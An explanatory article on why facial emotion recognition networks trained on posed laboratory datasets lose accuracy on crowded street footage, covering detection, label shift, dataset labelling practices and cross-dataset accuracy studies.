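# Why facial emotion recognition trained on posed faces transfers poorly to crowded street footage

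## What an emotion recogniser does and what a street camera gives it

An emotion recogniser is software that sorts faces in pictures by the emotion they appear to show. It takes a picture of one face and returns a score for each emotion on a fixed list. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 primary studies, lists driver monitoring, pain assessment, advertising and surveillance among the uses of facial emotion recognition. Developers trained many recognisers on sharp, frontal pictures of posed expressions, which people make on request or for a camera. A camera over a crowded street captures small, tilted and partly covered faces of people who are not posing.

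### One face through the pipeline

Suppose a camera is mounted on a lamp post above a shopping street. It has dozens of people in view, including a woman waiting at a crossing with her head half turned. Her face is about 40 pixels wide.

The software first has to find the woman's face, so a face detector scans the frame and draws a box around every region that resembles one. The usual choice is MTCNN, a chain of three small neural networks. Each network after the first refines the previous one's boxes, and the last also marks the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. If the detector misses the woman's face, the later steps can't process it. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, filmed people indoors with an ordinary 8-megapixel dome camera and published frames in which MTCNN missed the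 face or boxed hands and toes instead. They picked six frames to illustrate these failures, so the frames don't show how often they happen.

Next the software cuts out the box and aligns the face. Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021), in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, used the eyes to shift, turn and scale each face into a standard position. This levels a tilted head, but it cannot recover the cheek that the woman has turned away from the camera. *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026) treats detection as the only essential preparation and alignment as a strong aid. Alignment, however, depends on finding the facial landmarks. Pramerdorfer and Kampel (2016), in *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite an estimate that landmarks are located inaccurately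 in about 15% of the pictures in FER-2013, a dataset gathered from the web. Some developers therefore align a face only when the landmark detector's confidence score is high.

The network accepts pictures of only one size. Suresh and colleagues converted every face to greyscale and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, a common format. The woman's crop is 40 by 40, so it holds 1,600 of the 50,176 pixels the network requires. The software fills in the rest by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, which makes her picture as large as a studio portrait but adds no detail.

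Then comes the neural network itself, a long series of layers that each compute weighted sums of the values in the layer before. The last layer produces seven raw numbers, z₁ to z₇, one per label, and a function called softmax turns them into scores:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₇))

Every score is positive and the seven add up to one. The woman might get 0.41 for neutral, 0.27 for sadness, 0.17 for anger and 0.15 spread over the other four. The software picks the highest score and records her as neutral, just as it would if her neutral score were 0.99.

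A standard seven-label recogniser produces softmax scores that add up to one whatever the picture contains. It has no label for "too blurred to tell" or "not a face", so if the detector boxes a hand, the recogniser still gives it an emotion label.

On a street the interest is usually in the crowd, so the software repeats all this for every detected face and adds up the labels. This tally is known as "classify and count", and González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that it tends to inherit the bias of the underlying classifier. The software can also average the scores instead of choosing one label per face. Semerikov and Shamoi (2026) did this in *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis*, with 1,658 photographs from a climbing event divided into four time slots. Neutral averaged between 0.50 and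 0.58 in every slot, and they took this steadiness as a sign that the method is robust. But averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, and a recogniser that favours neutral when its confidence is low, as they say theirs typically does, will do so in all four slots. They had no true labels for the event to check against, and their summary of a "mildly positive" atmosphere seems inconsistent with their table, where sadness averages at least 0.15 in every slot and happiness never reaches 0.09.

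### The seven labels

Emotion recognisers use much the same labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The first six come from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions. Ekman (1992) discusses them in *An argument for basic emotions*, using "enjoyment" for happiness. Neutral is the label for a face that shows none of the six, which probably describes most faces on a street.

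Georgiou and colleagues distinguish the expression a face displays from the emotion the person feels, and they limit expression recognition to the first. The two are only loosely linked. Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for the common view that these six emotions can be recognised from the face. Suresh and colleagues conclude from that review that one emotion goes with many facial configurations and one configuration with many emotions. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the textbook expression of an emotion correlated with the experience of it at only 0.13 to 0.30, depending on the analysis. A label of "anger" on a face in street footage therefore describes, at best, the position of the brows and lips.

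An emotion label fits everyday faces badly, even as a description of brows and lips alone. *Facial Expression Analysis*, an older handbook chapter by Tian, Kanade and Cohn, notes that the full textbook expressions are fairly rare in daily life, where emotion more often shows in one or two small changes, such as tightened lips. Faces also move when people think, talk or exert themselves.

Some newer recognisers match the face against written descriptions or answer a question about it in free text, instead of choosing from a fixed list of emotions. Virtually all of them still begin with a detected face, according to Georgiou and colleagues, so they also miss any face that the detector misses.

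### Training and the held-out test

A recogniser gets its weights from supervised training. Developers run a batch of faces that people have labelled through the network, measure how far its scores are from the labels, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Suresh and colleagues used batches of 64 pictures for their single-dataset experiments and went through each dataset thirty times. The procedure doesn't mark which parts of a picture relate to emotion, so if the angry faces in a dataset happened to have darker backgrounds, the network could reduce its error by using the background.

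Developers set some of the labelled pictures aside before training and measure the network's accuracy on them afterwards. This held-out test can detect a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that depends on something all the pictures share, because the held-out ones share it too. JAFFE, a laboratory dataset in the experiments of Suresh and colleagues, consists of 213 pictures of ten Japanese women, and 22 of the pictures were used for testing. A high score on those 22 predicts a high score on more pictures of the same kind, but doesn't indicate how well the network would do on street footage.

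The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that wanted software to detect the roadside for self-driving cars and added pictures from a game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test pictures from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognise the single texture the engine used for every roadside.

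In 2016, Pramerdorfer and Kampel described the recognition of posed, frontal expressions under controlled conditions as a solved problem, but recognition under natural conditions as unsolved.

### Where the domain gap can open

A little notation makes the difference between training pictures and street pictures, the domain gap, easier to take apart. Let x be the picture and y its true label. P(x) is how often each kind of picture turns up, and P(y) how common each label is. P(x | y) describes what faces with a given label look like, and P(y | x) how likely each label is for a given picture. The frequency of each combination of picture and label, P(x, y), splits in two equivalent ways:

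P(x, y) = P(x | y) · P(y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

A held-out test is informative about later use only if P(x, y) is the same in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a contract that deployment often breaks. A domain gap exists whenever P(x, y) differs between the street and the training data, and it matters a good deal which part has changed.

**A change in P(x) alone.** At dusk the camera sends darker pictures of the same street. Angry and calm faces darken alike, and any given picture should still get the same label as before. P(x) has changed while P(y | x) has not, which statisticians call covariate shift. "Alone" is a slight exaggeration, as González and colleagues explain, because P(x) is the sum of P(x | y) · P(y) over all labels and cannot change unless at least one of those terms changes. Here P(x | y) has changed, since the faces under every label are darker.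 The recogniser may still fail because it learned P(y | x) from its training pictures, and if few of those were dark, training did little to teach it how to label dark ones.

**Label shift** is a change only in P(y), the share of faces with each label. When a football crowd comes past after a lost match, there are more sad and angry faces than an hour earlier, but sad faces look the same as before. Some laboratory datasets make label shift likely because they hold the same number of pictures for each of the seven labels, about 14% each. If a picture is equally typical of anger and of neutral, equal shares in training make equal scores correct for the two labels. On a street where neutral faces outnumber angry ones by forty to one, the odds for the same picture are forty to one in favour of neutral, but the recogniser still scores the two labels equally.

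**A change in P(x | y).** Someone who poses anger for a photographer lowers the brows and presses the lips hard, while an angry pedestrian may only tighten the lips a little. This changes which images belong under "anger" and, unlike the shift at dusk, also changes P(y | x). Slightly tight lips would nearly always mean neutral among posed faces but sometimes mean anger on the street, so even a recogniser that had learned its training data perfectly would apply the wrong rule there.

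Street footage changes all three at once. The camera alters the pictures. Even indoors, Das and colleagues found blur, caps, and faces cut off by doors, seen from the side or bent downwards. Passers-by do not show the seven expressions equally often, and they are not posing. The changes also depend on one another. Tian and colleagues cite an observational study in which people typically smiled while turning towards another person, so a fixed camera will catch many smiles at an angle, and head position will change together with expression. This makes the output hard to correct by calculation, because the standard correction for covariate shift requires P(y | x) to stay the same, and the one for label shift requires P(x | y) to stay the same.

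### Reading the errors

Accuracy is the share of faces that get the right label, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. A confusion matrix separates them by showing, for each true label, how often the recogniser returned each possible label. The invented example below is cut down to three labels, with 100 test faces each.

| True label | Returned: anger | Returned: happiness | Returned: neutral |
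|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Happiness | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Neutral | 10 | 5 | 85 |

The recogniser got 245 of 300 faces right, an accuracy of 82%. It found 70 of the 100 angry faces (first row), so its recall for anger is 70%. It returned "anger" 82 times (first column) and was right 70 times, so its precision for anger is 85%.

If the same recogniser is used on a street and only P(y) changes, 1,000 passers-by might include 20 with angry faces, 100 with happy faces and 880 with neutral ones. At the error rates in the table, the recogniser labels 14 of the 20 angry faces correctly, so recall is still 70%. It also labels 2 happy faces and 88 neutral ones as angry. Only 14 of the 104 faces labelled angry are angry, so precision falls from 85% to 13%, and the recogniser counts about five times as many angry faces as there are. Accuracy rises to 85% because most of the faces are neutral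 and the recogniser is fairly good at those.

This is the mild case because it assumes that the rows of the table stay the same on street footage. If P(x | y) changes too, the rows will change, and the new ones cannot be worked out from the recogniser's output. Dive into Deep Learning notes that a confusion matrix needs true labels, which pictures from actual use don't have.

Someone considering a particular product for a particular street therefore needs to know only whether they can trust that software's output on that camera. An accuracy figure published for another set of pictures is not enough to establish this. A confusion matrix for faces from that camera would help a lot, but somebody has to label those faces first.

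## What the training pictures show and who labelled them

Until someone labels faces from the street camera itself, a buyer can at least examine the recogniser's training pictures. Four questions cover most of what matters: who made the expression and why, what the camera, angle and light were, who chose the label, and how common each label is. The expression and the camera conditions determine how the faces under each label look, P(x | y), and the share of each label is P(y). The choice of label determines what y means. "Anger" can mean that a researcher told someone to look angry, that a web page carried the word "enraged", or that most of forty students saw anger in the picture.

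The papers that introduced public datasets usually describe fairly well what the pictures show and who labelled them. This is harder to find out for commercial products. Büdenbender, Höfling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training machine learning algorithms for automatic facial coding* that such software is typically proprietary and that it is mostly unclear how its developers trained it, so a buyer may have to ask the vendor.

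### Laboratory datasets

JAFFE, CK+, KDEF and Oulu-CASIA are typical laboratory datasets, and they contain few people. JAFFE shows ten women, KDEF shows 70 amateur actors, Oulu-CASIA shows 80 people, and the part of CK+ that Suresh and colleagues used shows 123. In total, fewer than 300 people represent everyone who might walk down a street.

Researchers asked the people in posed pictures to make particular expressions, and they usually labelled each picture with the emotion they had requested. If they asked someone for fear, they labelled the picture "fear" even if the person looked only vaguely alarmed. This saves work and keeps the labelling consistent, because nobody has to interpret the face afterwards. But the recogniser learns how people look when they are trying to show a researcher an emotion, which pedestrians rarely do.

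The pictures also show these attempts at their clearest. The short sequences in CK+ and Oulu-CASIA run from a neutral face to the peak of the expression, and Suresh and colleagues kept the last frame of each, plus one neutral picture per person. A street camera catches faces at arbitrary moments, so many of the expressions it records will be half formed or fading.

KDEF and Oulu-CASIA contain some of the variation found on a street. KDEF includes pictures taken from five angles, and Oulu-CASIA includes three kinds of illumination, in both visible and near-infrared light. However, Suresh and colleagues followed earlier papers in using only the frontal pictures from KDEF and only the normally lit, visible-light ones from Oulu-CASIA. A product description may therefore name a dataset that has side views even though the developers left them out of the training.

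### FER-2013 came from Google

The pictures in FER-2013 came from a Google image search, although they can look like laboratory pictures because they are small, grey and closely cropped. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, describe how Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville built the dataset for a machine-learning contest. Carrier and Courville combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make nearly 600 search queries. They kept the first 1,000 pictures for each query and ran a face detector over them. Human labellers then rejected pictures with the wrong label, corrected the cropping where necessary and removed some of the duplicates. The remaining crops were reduced to 48 by 48 grey pixels, and two colleagues mapped the emotion words to the usual seven labels. The contest dataset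 holds 35,887 pictures.

Each label therefore began as a search word, which a human screener only had to accept or reject. Goodfellow ran a small experiment to test how often people would choose the same label on their own, and their accuracy on FER-2013 was 65%, plus or minus 5. For comparison, he collected 1,500 pictures of members of his laboratory acting out the seven expressions, and human accuracy on those was 68%, plus or minus 5. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that any label errors in FER-2013 do not make the task much harder for humans, but the comparison supports this only weakly.

 

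The acted pictures cannot have wrong labels, since each person knew which expression to make, but they may show poor acting, as the paper acknowledges. If the web faces are clearer than the acted ones, the web pictures could have a fair number of wrong labels and still get similar scores.

Albanie and Vedaldi (2016), in *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV*, repeated the test with 500 faces from FER-2013 and at least four annotations per face. They added a running score and a leaderboard, which improved the annotators' performance, but accuracy still reached only 58.2%, plus or minus 8 points between annotators. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.574.

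Software soon passed both human figures. The contest winner reached 71.2%, and the best network that Albanie and Vedaldi trained reached 72.9%. These scores measure agreement with labels that came from search words and screeners, and a network trained on 28,709 such pictures can pick up regularities of that process that a newcomer doesn't know. The higher scores therefore don't establish that the networks read faces better than people do.

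FER-2013 is more varied than a studio dataset, but searching for emotion words still favours strong expressions on faces turned towards the camera. A search for "enraged" tends to return photographs that somebody has captioned that way or placed beside a text about rage, and people do that with pictures in which the rage is obvious. The face detector then misses some of the faces that are small or turned away, and the screeners reject those that don't look enraged. A picture of a mildly irritated woman at a crossing is therefore unlikely to enter the dataset. This bias is inferred from the procedure, not measured. Albanie and Vedaldi, whose annotators did worse on film stills (53.0%), similarly suggest in passing that this may be because internet searches return fairly representative examples of each expression.

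### Other ways to choose a label

Li, Deng and Du describe a more careful procedure for RAF-DB in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*. They selected pictures from Flickr with keywords such as "giggle", "rage" and "terrified", so the selection probably has a similar bias, but annotators rather than keywords determined the labels. After an hour's tutorial, 315 students and university staff sorted the pictures into the seven labels until each picture had about 40 votes. An algorithm estimated how reliable each annotator was, and the researchers kept the votes of 285.

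Many of the pictures did not fit a single label. Li and colleagues accepted a label if it received more than a seventh of the weighted votes for a picture. By that rule, 15,339 of the 29,672 pictures had exactly one label, and the other 48% had at least two. The seven-label version of RAF-DB, which Suresh and colleagues used, contains only the 15,339 pictures with one label. Training on it therefore leaves out the ambiguous faces, which also appear in street footage.

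An older recogniser can also affect which faces the annotators see. *FERV39k*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues, presents 38,935 short video clips from films, television and online sources. The researchers cut about 4,000 videos into clips automatically, then used a trained expression detector to refine the selection before people labelled it. A dataset built this way may underrepresent expressions that the detector misses.

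Albanie and Vedaldi tried to label faces without relying on anyone's judgment of the expression. They collected reactions from the game show *Deal or No Deal* and labelled each by whether the prize just revealed was good or bad news for the contestant. The faces were spontaneous and the labels objective, but annotators who watched video of the faces chose the correct label of the two only 62% of the time. One reason may be that contestants can react to bad news with an ironic smile.

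### How many "in the wild" pictures are posed

Researchers call web-collected datasets "in the wild", which suggests that the people in them were not posing. Khan and Stinson (2025) checked this for two of the best-known datasets in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They drew 381 pictures from the 291,651 hand-labelled ones in AffectNet and 380 from the seven-label version of RAF-DB, and judged whether each was posed.

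They classified smiles by action units, the numbered muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System. A smile counted as genuine if it combined raised cheeks (AU6), pulled-up lip corners (AU12) and parted lips (AU25), and as posed if only the raised cheeks were missing. They found no consistent method for the other expressions, so they relied on circumstantial evidence. They took as signs of posing a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, a single-colour background, or a direct look into the camera under strong artificial light.

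By these criteria, 46.5% of the AffectNet pictures (95% confidence interval 41.3% to 51.6%) and 35.3% of the RAF-DB pictures (30.4% to 40.2%) were posed.

The criteria can err in both directions. A family posing in a sunny park may pass as spontaneous, and a talk-show guest laughing helplessly towards a well-lit camera may pass as posed. Background, gaze and light only hint at why a person made the expression. The smile rule could also count some posed smiles as genuine, because Höfling, Alpers and colleagues (2022), in *What's in a face*, measured trained actors posing joy and found raised cheeks as well as pulled-up lip corners. Khan and Stinson also report no measure of agreement between judges.

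The percentages also don't estimate the share of posed pictures in the full datasets, because Khan and Stinson drew equal numbers from every label to avoid a sample full of happy faces. Happy faces make up about an eighth of their AffectNet sample but nearly half of the dataset. The true share is above 46.5% if happy faces are posed more often than the others, and below it if they are posed less often. The confidence intervals don't account for this imbalance. Still, film scenes and plain studio backdrops are fairly good signs of posing, and misjudgements alone seem unlikely to produce shares this large.

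The two datasets also show some groups of people more than others. Only 4% of the sampled faces had the darkest skin tones, and Li and colleagues describe the people in RAF-DB as 77% Caucasian, 15% Asian and 8% African-American.

### How common each label is

Laboratory datasets are often balanced because every person performs every expression. The balance of web-collected datasets depends on what the searches return. The table gives each label's percentage share of the training portions that Suresh and colleagues used.

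| Dataset | Neutral | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CK+ | 28.4 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 5.8 | 15.9 | 6.7 | 19.1 |
| FER-2013 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| RAF-DB | 20.6 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 38.9 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| AffectNet | 26.4 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 47.3 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

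Oulu-CASIA has the same equal shares as KDEF, and JAFFE comes close. CK+ shows that a laboratory dataset need not be balanced.

The share of each emotion in the web datasets does not show how common that emotion is elsewhere. Fear is about six times as common in FER-2013 as in RAF-DB or AffectNet, most likely because of the choice of search words. Carrier and Courville kept the same number of results for every query, so a longer list of words for fear would have produced more frightened faces.

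These differences affect how a network labels ambiguous faces. If a face is equally typical of happiness and of neutral, a network that has learned AffectNet's label shares should favour happiness by 1.8 to 1, while one that has learned CK+'s shares should favour neutral by the same ratio. Developers can rebalance the labels during training, but the examples of a rare label still offer little variety. FER-2013's training set has only 436 disgusted faces, and AffectNet has 35 happy faces for every disgusted one.

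A training set also can't copy the label distribution of "real life", because that distribution changes with the setting. In FERV39k, 18% of the clips from scenes of terror are labelled as fear, and 33% of those from live shows are labelled as happiness.

### Strength, muscles and timing

Posed expressions are stronger on average than spontaneous ones. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, compared nine databases of posed expressions with five of spontaneous ones, filmed in a laboratory as people reacted to videos or tasks. They showed a sample of 162 clips to 124 observers, each of whom rated half. On a seven-point scale, the posed expressions averaged 4.53 for intensity and the spontaneous ones 3.66. The spontaneous expressions scored higher for naturalness, averaging 4.86 compared with 3.69 for the posed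 ones.

When expressions are subtle, software loses more accuracy than people do. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier test in which a program recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. Human accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%.

Posed and spontaneous expressions also differ in which facial muscles move. Krumhuber and colleagues scored how closely the action units in each video matched the textbook combination for its emotion, and posed expressions averaged 50.8 against 34.3 for spontaneous ones. One possible reason is that the brain controls voluntary and involuntary facial movements through separate pathways.

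Both papers cite evidence that posed and spontaneous expressions differ in duration and symmetry. A recogniser that works on single pictures cannot use duration as a clue, but duration still affects its results because a brief expression appears in fewer frames.

### Posed and spontaneous faces in the studio

Krumhuber and colleagues ran FACET, a commercial program, on 3,812 videos from the 14 databases. It identified the intended emotion in 70.3% of the posed videos and 44.5% of the spontaneous ones. Guessing among six emotions would give 17%. Posing does not account for the whole 26-point gap, because the spontaneous videos also tended to show smaller faces and more head movement. Accuracy fell when the head tilted or moved across the picture. Recording quality is a wider problem in such comparisons, since databases of spontaneous expressions are often technically poorer, as *Opportunities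 and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* notes.

Posed databases also vary widely. FACET scored 97% on two databases in which people made specific expressions or facial movements on request, but 34% on GEMEP, in which actors played out emotional scenarios. It scored 58% on UT Dallas, a database of spontaneous expressions.

Dupré and colleagues chose two databases with more similar filming, using 467 posed videos from BU-4DFE and 470 spontaneous ones from UT Dallas. Both show frontal faces at close range, with a fixed camera and adequate light, although BU-4DFE has higher resolution. Eight commercial products classified between 48% and 62% of the 937 videos correctly, compared with 72% for 14 human observers. The two best products came close to the humans on posed expressions, but most of the eight did worse on spontaneous ones.

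Krumhuber and colleagues' results for the same two databases show the size of that loss for one product, FACET. It scored 68% on BU-4DFE and 58% on UT Dallas, a gap of 10 points instead of 26. The mix of emotions probably makes even this gap too small. In Dupré and colleagues' sample, 196 of the 470 spontaneous videos showed happiness, the easiest emotion to recognise, and only three showed anger.

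In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019) used the same camera to record 65 volunteers making two sets of expressions. The volunteers first showed how they would look in six situations, such as smelling kitchen garbage or finding a kitten in a box that should have been empty. They then copied photographs of textbook expressions. FaceReader, another commercial program, scored every face for each emotion. For the copied photographs, the intended emotion scored highest in all six cases. For the imagined situations, it scored clearly higher than all the others only for happiness and surprise. Anger and sadness did not score reliably above neutral, and fear scored below it.

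The action units show that volunteers who imagined the garbage wrinkled their noses less than when they copied the photograph of disgust. In the analysis by Krumhuber and colleagues, a wrinkled nose was the strongest predictor that FACET would recognise disgust. When the volunteers imagined being alone in the dark, they raised their upper eyelids and stretched their lips less than the textbook expression of fear requires. The experiment shows that the software depends on one particular way of posing, but it does not compare posed with spontaneous expressions, because the volunteers were posing in both conditions.

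It also matters whether the people posing have been trained to do it. Höfling and colleagues asked 70 students to copy expressions and compared them with pictures of 70 trained actors from KDEF and two similar collections. For joy, FaceReader's average score for the intended emotion, out of 100, was 95.3 for the actors and 79.0 for the students. For fear, it was 74.3 and 22.7. The two groups were photographed with different cameras, and the researchers corrected for the students' resting faces to reduce the effect of that difference.

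Büdenbender and colleagues then tested such pictures as training data, using 69 actors and 69 students. They trained three simple models only on action unit strengths, so background and lighting could affect the results only by distorting those measurements. Models trained on the actors correctly identified 83% to 87% of held-out actor pictures but only 53% to 70% of student pictures, and they labelled too many students as neutral. Models trained on the students correctly identified 86% to 92% of held-out student pictures and 83% to 87% of actor pictures. The students were also posing, so accuracy could fall further on pedestrians who are not posing.

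## How much accuracy is lost from one dataset to another

Büdenbender and colleagues' models lost accuracy when the faces changed from posing actors to posing students. Switching to a different dataset changes the people, cameras and labelling habits at the same time. Researchers measure the loss by training a network on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing its score with that of a network trained on the test dataset itself.

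### Twelve datasets, each tested on the others

Suresh and colleagues trained a separate copy of ResNet-50, a common image network already trained to tell people apart, on each of twelve datasets and tested every copy on all twelve. Six of the datasets came from laboratories. The other six, called web datasets here, came from web searches, films and YouTube. The researchers prepared every picture the same way, and each score is an average over five training runs. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of six of the networks on five of the datasets.

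| Trained on (training pictures) | CK+ | KDEF | SFEW | RAF-DB | FER-2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ (345) | 90.9 | 54.3 | 26.4 | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| KDEF (784) | 82.3 | 89.8 | 24.6 | 40.0 | 31.6 |
| SFEW (743) | 48.2 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| RAF-DB (9,816) | 80.0 | 60.8 | 45.6 | 85.3 | 54.6 |
| FER-2013 (28,709) | 75.0 | 55.3 | 44.4 | 65.0 | 70.5 |
| AffectNet (227,120) | 83.6 | 77.8 | 53.0 | 79.8 | 57.7 |

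Each row is a network, and each column is a set of test pictures. Scores are best compared within a column, where the test pictures are the same. In the RAF-DB column, the network trained on RAF-DB scored 85.3% and the one trained on KDEF scored 40.0%, so training on KDEF instead lowered accuracy by 45 points.

Comparing scores along a row mixes this loss with the difficulty of the test pictures. The AffectNet network scored 83.6% on CK+ and only 53.0% on SFEW, a collection of film stills, but SFEW is hard for every network. Even the one trained on SFEW's own 743 stills scored only 45.7% on it.

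Over all 132 combinations of different training and test datasets, accuracy averaged 42.0%. Networks tested on the dataset they had trained on averaged 76.4%.

Random guessing among seven labels would score 14.3%, which is too low a baseline for judging the 42.0% accuracy on many of these datasets. About 39% of the RAF-DB training pictures show happiness. If the test pictures have a similar mix, a program that called every face happy would score about 39%, nearly matching the KDEF network's 40.0%.

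### Five datasets at a time

Single datasets have quirks, so Suresh and colleagues also trained networks on several datasets together. They had six laboratory datasets and six web datasets, and they trained each network on five of one kind, leaving out a different one each time. This gave six networks of each kind. They did not test any network on a dataset it had trained on, so cells below hold a single figure where only one network could be tested and a range where several could.

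| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on five laboratory datasets | Trained on five web datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 90.9 | 87.7 | 78.2–90.5 |
| KDEF | 89.8 | 76.9 | 64.7–78.2 |
| JAFFE | 90.9 | 48.2 | 40.0–50.9 |
| RAF-DB | 85.3 | 47.2–50.6 | 78.9 |
| FER-2013 | 70.5 | 34.5–40.7 | 58.7 |
| SFEW | 45.7 | 26.0–31.1 | 53.5 |
| Aff-Wild2 | 58.5 | 26.9–35.7 | 60.6 |

The laboratory networks lost 35 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on RAF-DB, 30 to 36 on FER-2013 and 15 to 20 on SFEW. On Aff-Wild2, which consists of frames from YouTube reaction videos, their accuracy was below the 41% achieved by labeling every test frame "neutral".

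The loss could be very small in the other direction, from web pictures to posed faces. The best web-trained network scored 90.5% on CK+, against 90.9% for the network trained on CK+ itself. The CK+ test portion has only 44 pictures, so the difference is less than one picture. CK+ is also easy to classify because its faces are frontal and shown at the peak of the expression. On JAFFE, even the best web-trained network lost 40 points.

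The datasets differ in too many ways besides the source of their faces for us to conclude that posed faces teach a network little about natural ones, or that web faces prepare it for both posed and natural faces.

### Small training sets

Five laboratory datasets together supplied between 1,959 and 2,941 training pictures, while five web datasets supplied between 55,071 and 281,448. Suresh and colleagues estimated that accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset rises by 10.2 points for every tenfold increase in training pictures (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 11.7). A hundredfold increase would then add about 20 points, which would account for the whole gap between networks trained on laboratory and web pictures on FER-2013, and two thirds of the 30-point gap on RAF-DB.

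This estimate probably overstates the effect of dataset size. The largest datasets all came from the web, so the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that makes web pictures better training material.

A fairer comparison uses datasets of similar size, such as KDEF, with 784 training pictures, and SFEW, with 743. The network trained on SFEW beat the one trained on KDEF by 10 points on both RAF-DB and FER-2013 but lost to it by 34 on CK+, so the setting matters even when the datasets are similar in size. But when Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second network, Inception-ResNet, the advantage of training on SFEW stayed at 10 points on FER-2013 and shrank to less than half a point on RAF-DB.

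IASLab, a laboratory dataset with 1,152 training pictures, and EmotioNet, a web dataset with 912, make another such pair. On RAF-DB, the network trained on EmotioNet scored 43.0% and the one trained on IASLab scored 38.0%, even though the EmotioNet network presumably missed the 22% of test faces that are neutral. EmotioNet has no neutral pictures, so its network could not learn that label.

These advantages are small compared with the effect of a very large dataset. On RAF-DB, the network trained on AffectNet scored 30 points higher than the one trained on SFEW. Much of the laboratory networks' low accuracy on web faces therefore seems to come from being trained on so few pictures.

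The number of pictures isn't a perfect measure either. Aff-Wild2 has 50% more training pictures than RAF-DB, but the network trained on it did worse on all ten of the remaining datasets. Frames from the same video show the same person, so 14,891 frames may contain much less variety than 14,891 separate photos.

On laboratory faces, networks trained on laboratory pictures did slightly better than a network trained on about twenty times as many web pictures. The laboratory networks, each trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, averaged 60% accuracy. The web network trained without AffectNet averaged 57% on the same six datasets.

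### Label shares and label meanings

Some of the loss could come from label shift, a difference in how often each emotion appears in the training and test data, since most of the laboratory datasets are balanced and most of the web datasets are not. AffectNet allows a partial check because its 3,500 test pictures are spread evenly over the seven labels, much like the laboratory training sets. Networks trained on the laboratory datasets still scored 12 to 15 points lower on these pictures than the network trained on AffectNet, so label shift can't fully explain the loss.

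They may well be part of it, though. The web network trained without AffectNet beat the laboratory networks by only 5 to 8 points on this evenly spread test, much less than on RAF-DB or FER-2013. It also had fewer training pictures than the other web networks, which could explain some of the difference.

Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, trained two newer networks, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, on each of 24 datasets and tested them on the rest. During training, they gave errors on rare labels more weight to reduce the influence of label shares. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

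| Training dataset | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other 23 |
|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| KDEF | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| RAF-DB | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| FER-2013 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| AffectNet | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on AffectNet still gave the best results on other datasets, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on its large share of happy faces. The model trained on CK+ lost more than half of its score on other datasets, even though 14 of those 23 were also recorded under controlled conditions. A change of studio, people and instructions is evidently enough to cause a large drop in score.

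Li and Deng (2019) argue in *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* that annotators interpret the same expressions differently from one dataset to the next, which changes P(y | x), the probability of a label given an image.

Suresh and colleagues' web network, trained on 253,482 pictures from five other web datasets, scored 12 points lower on FER-2013 than the network trained on FER-2013 itself. Studio posing can't explain a loss between web datasets, but differences in labelling may. FER-2013's labels began as search words, and another group later had ten crowd workers relabel each picture, producing a dataset called FERPlus.

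In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger network on RAF-DB and tested it on FERPlus, a relabelled version of FER-2013. It scored 74.5%, while Suresh and colleagues' RAF-DB network had scored 54.6% on the original FER-2013. The larger network is better in general, but the two were only 4 points apart on AffectNet, so the new labels are a likely reason for much of the 20-point difference.

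### Traces of the dataset, and of the people in it

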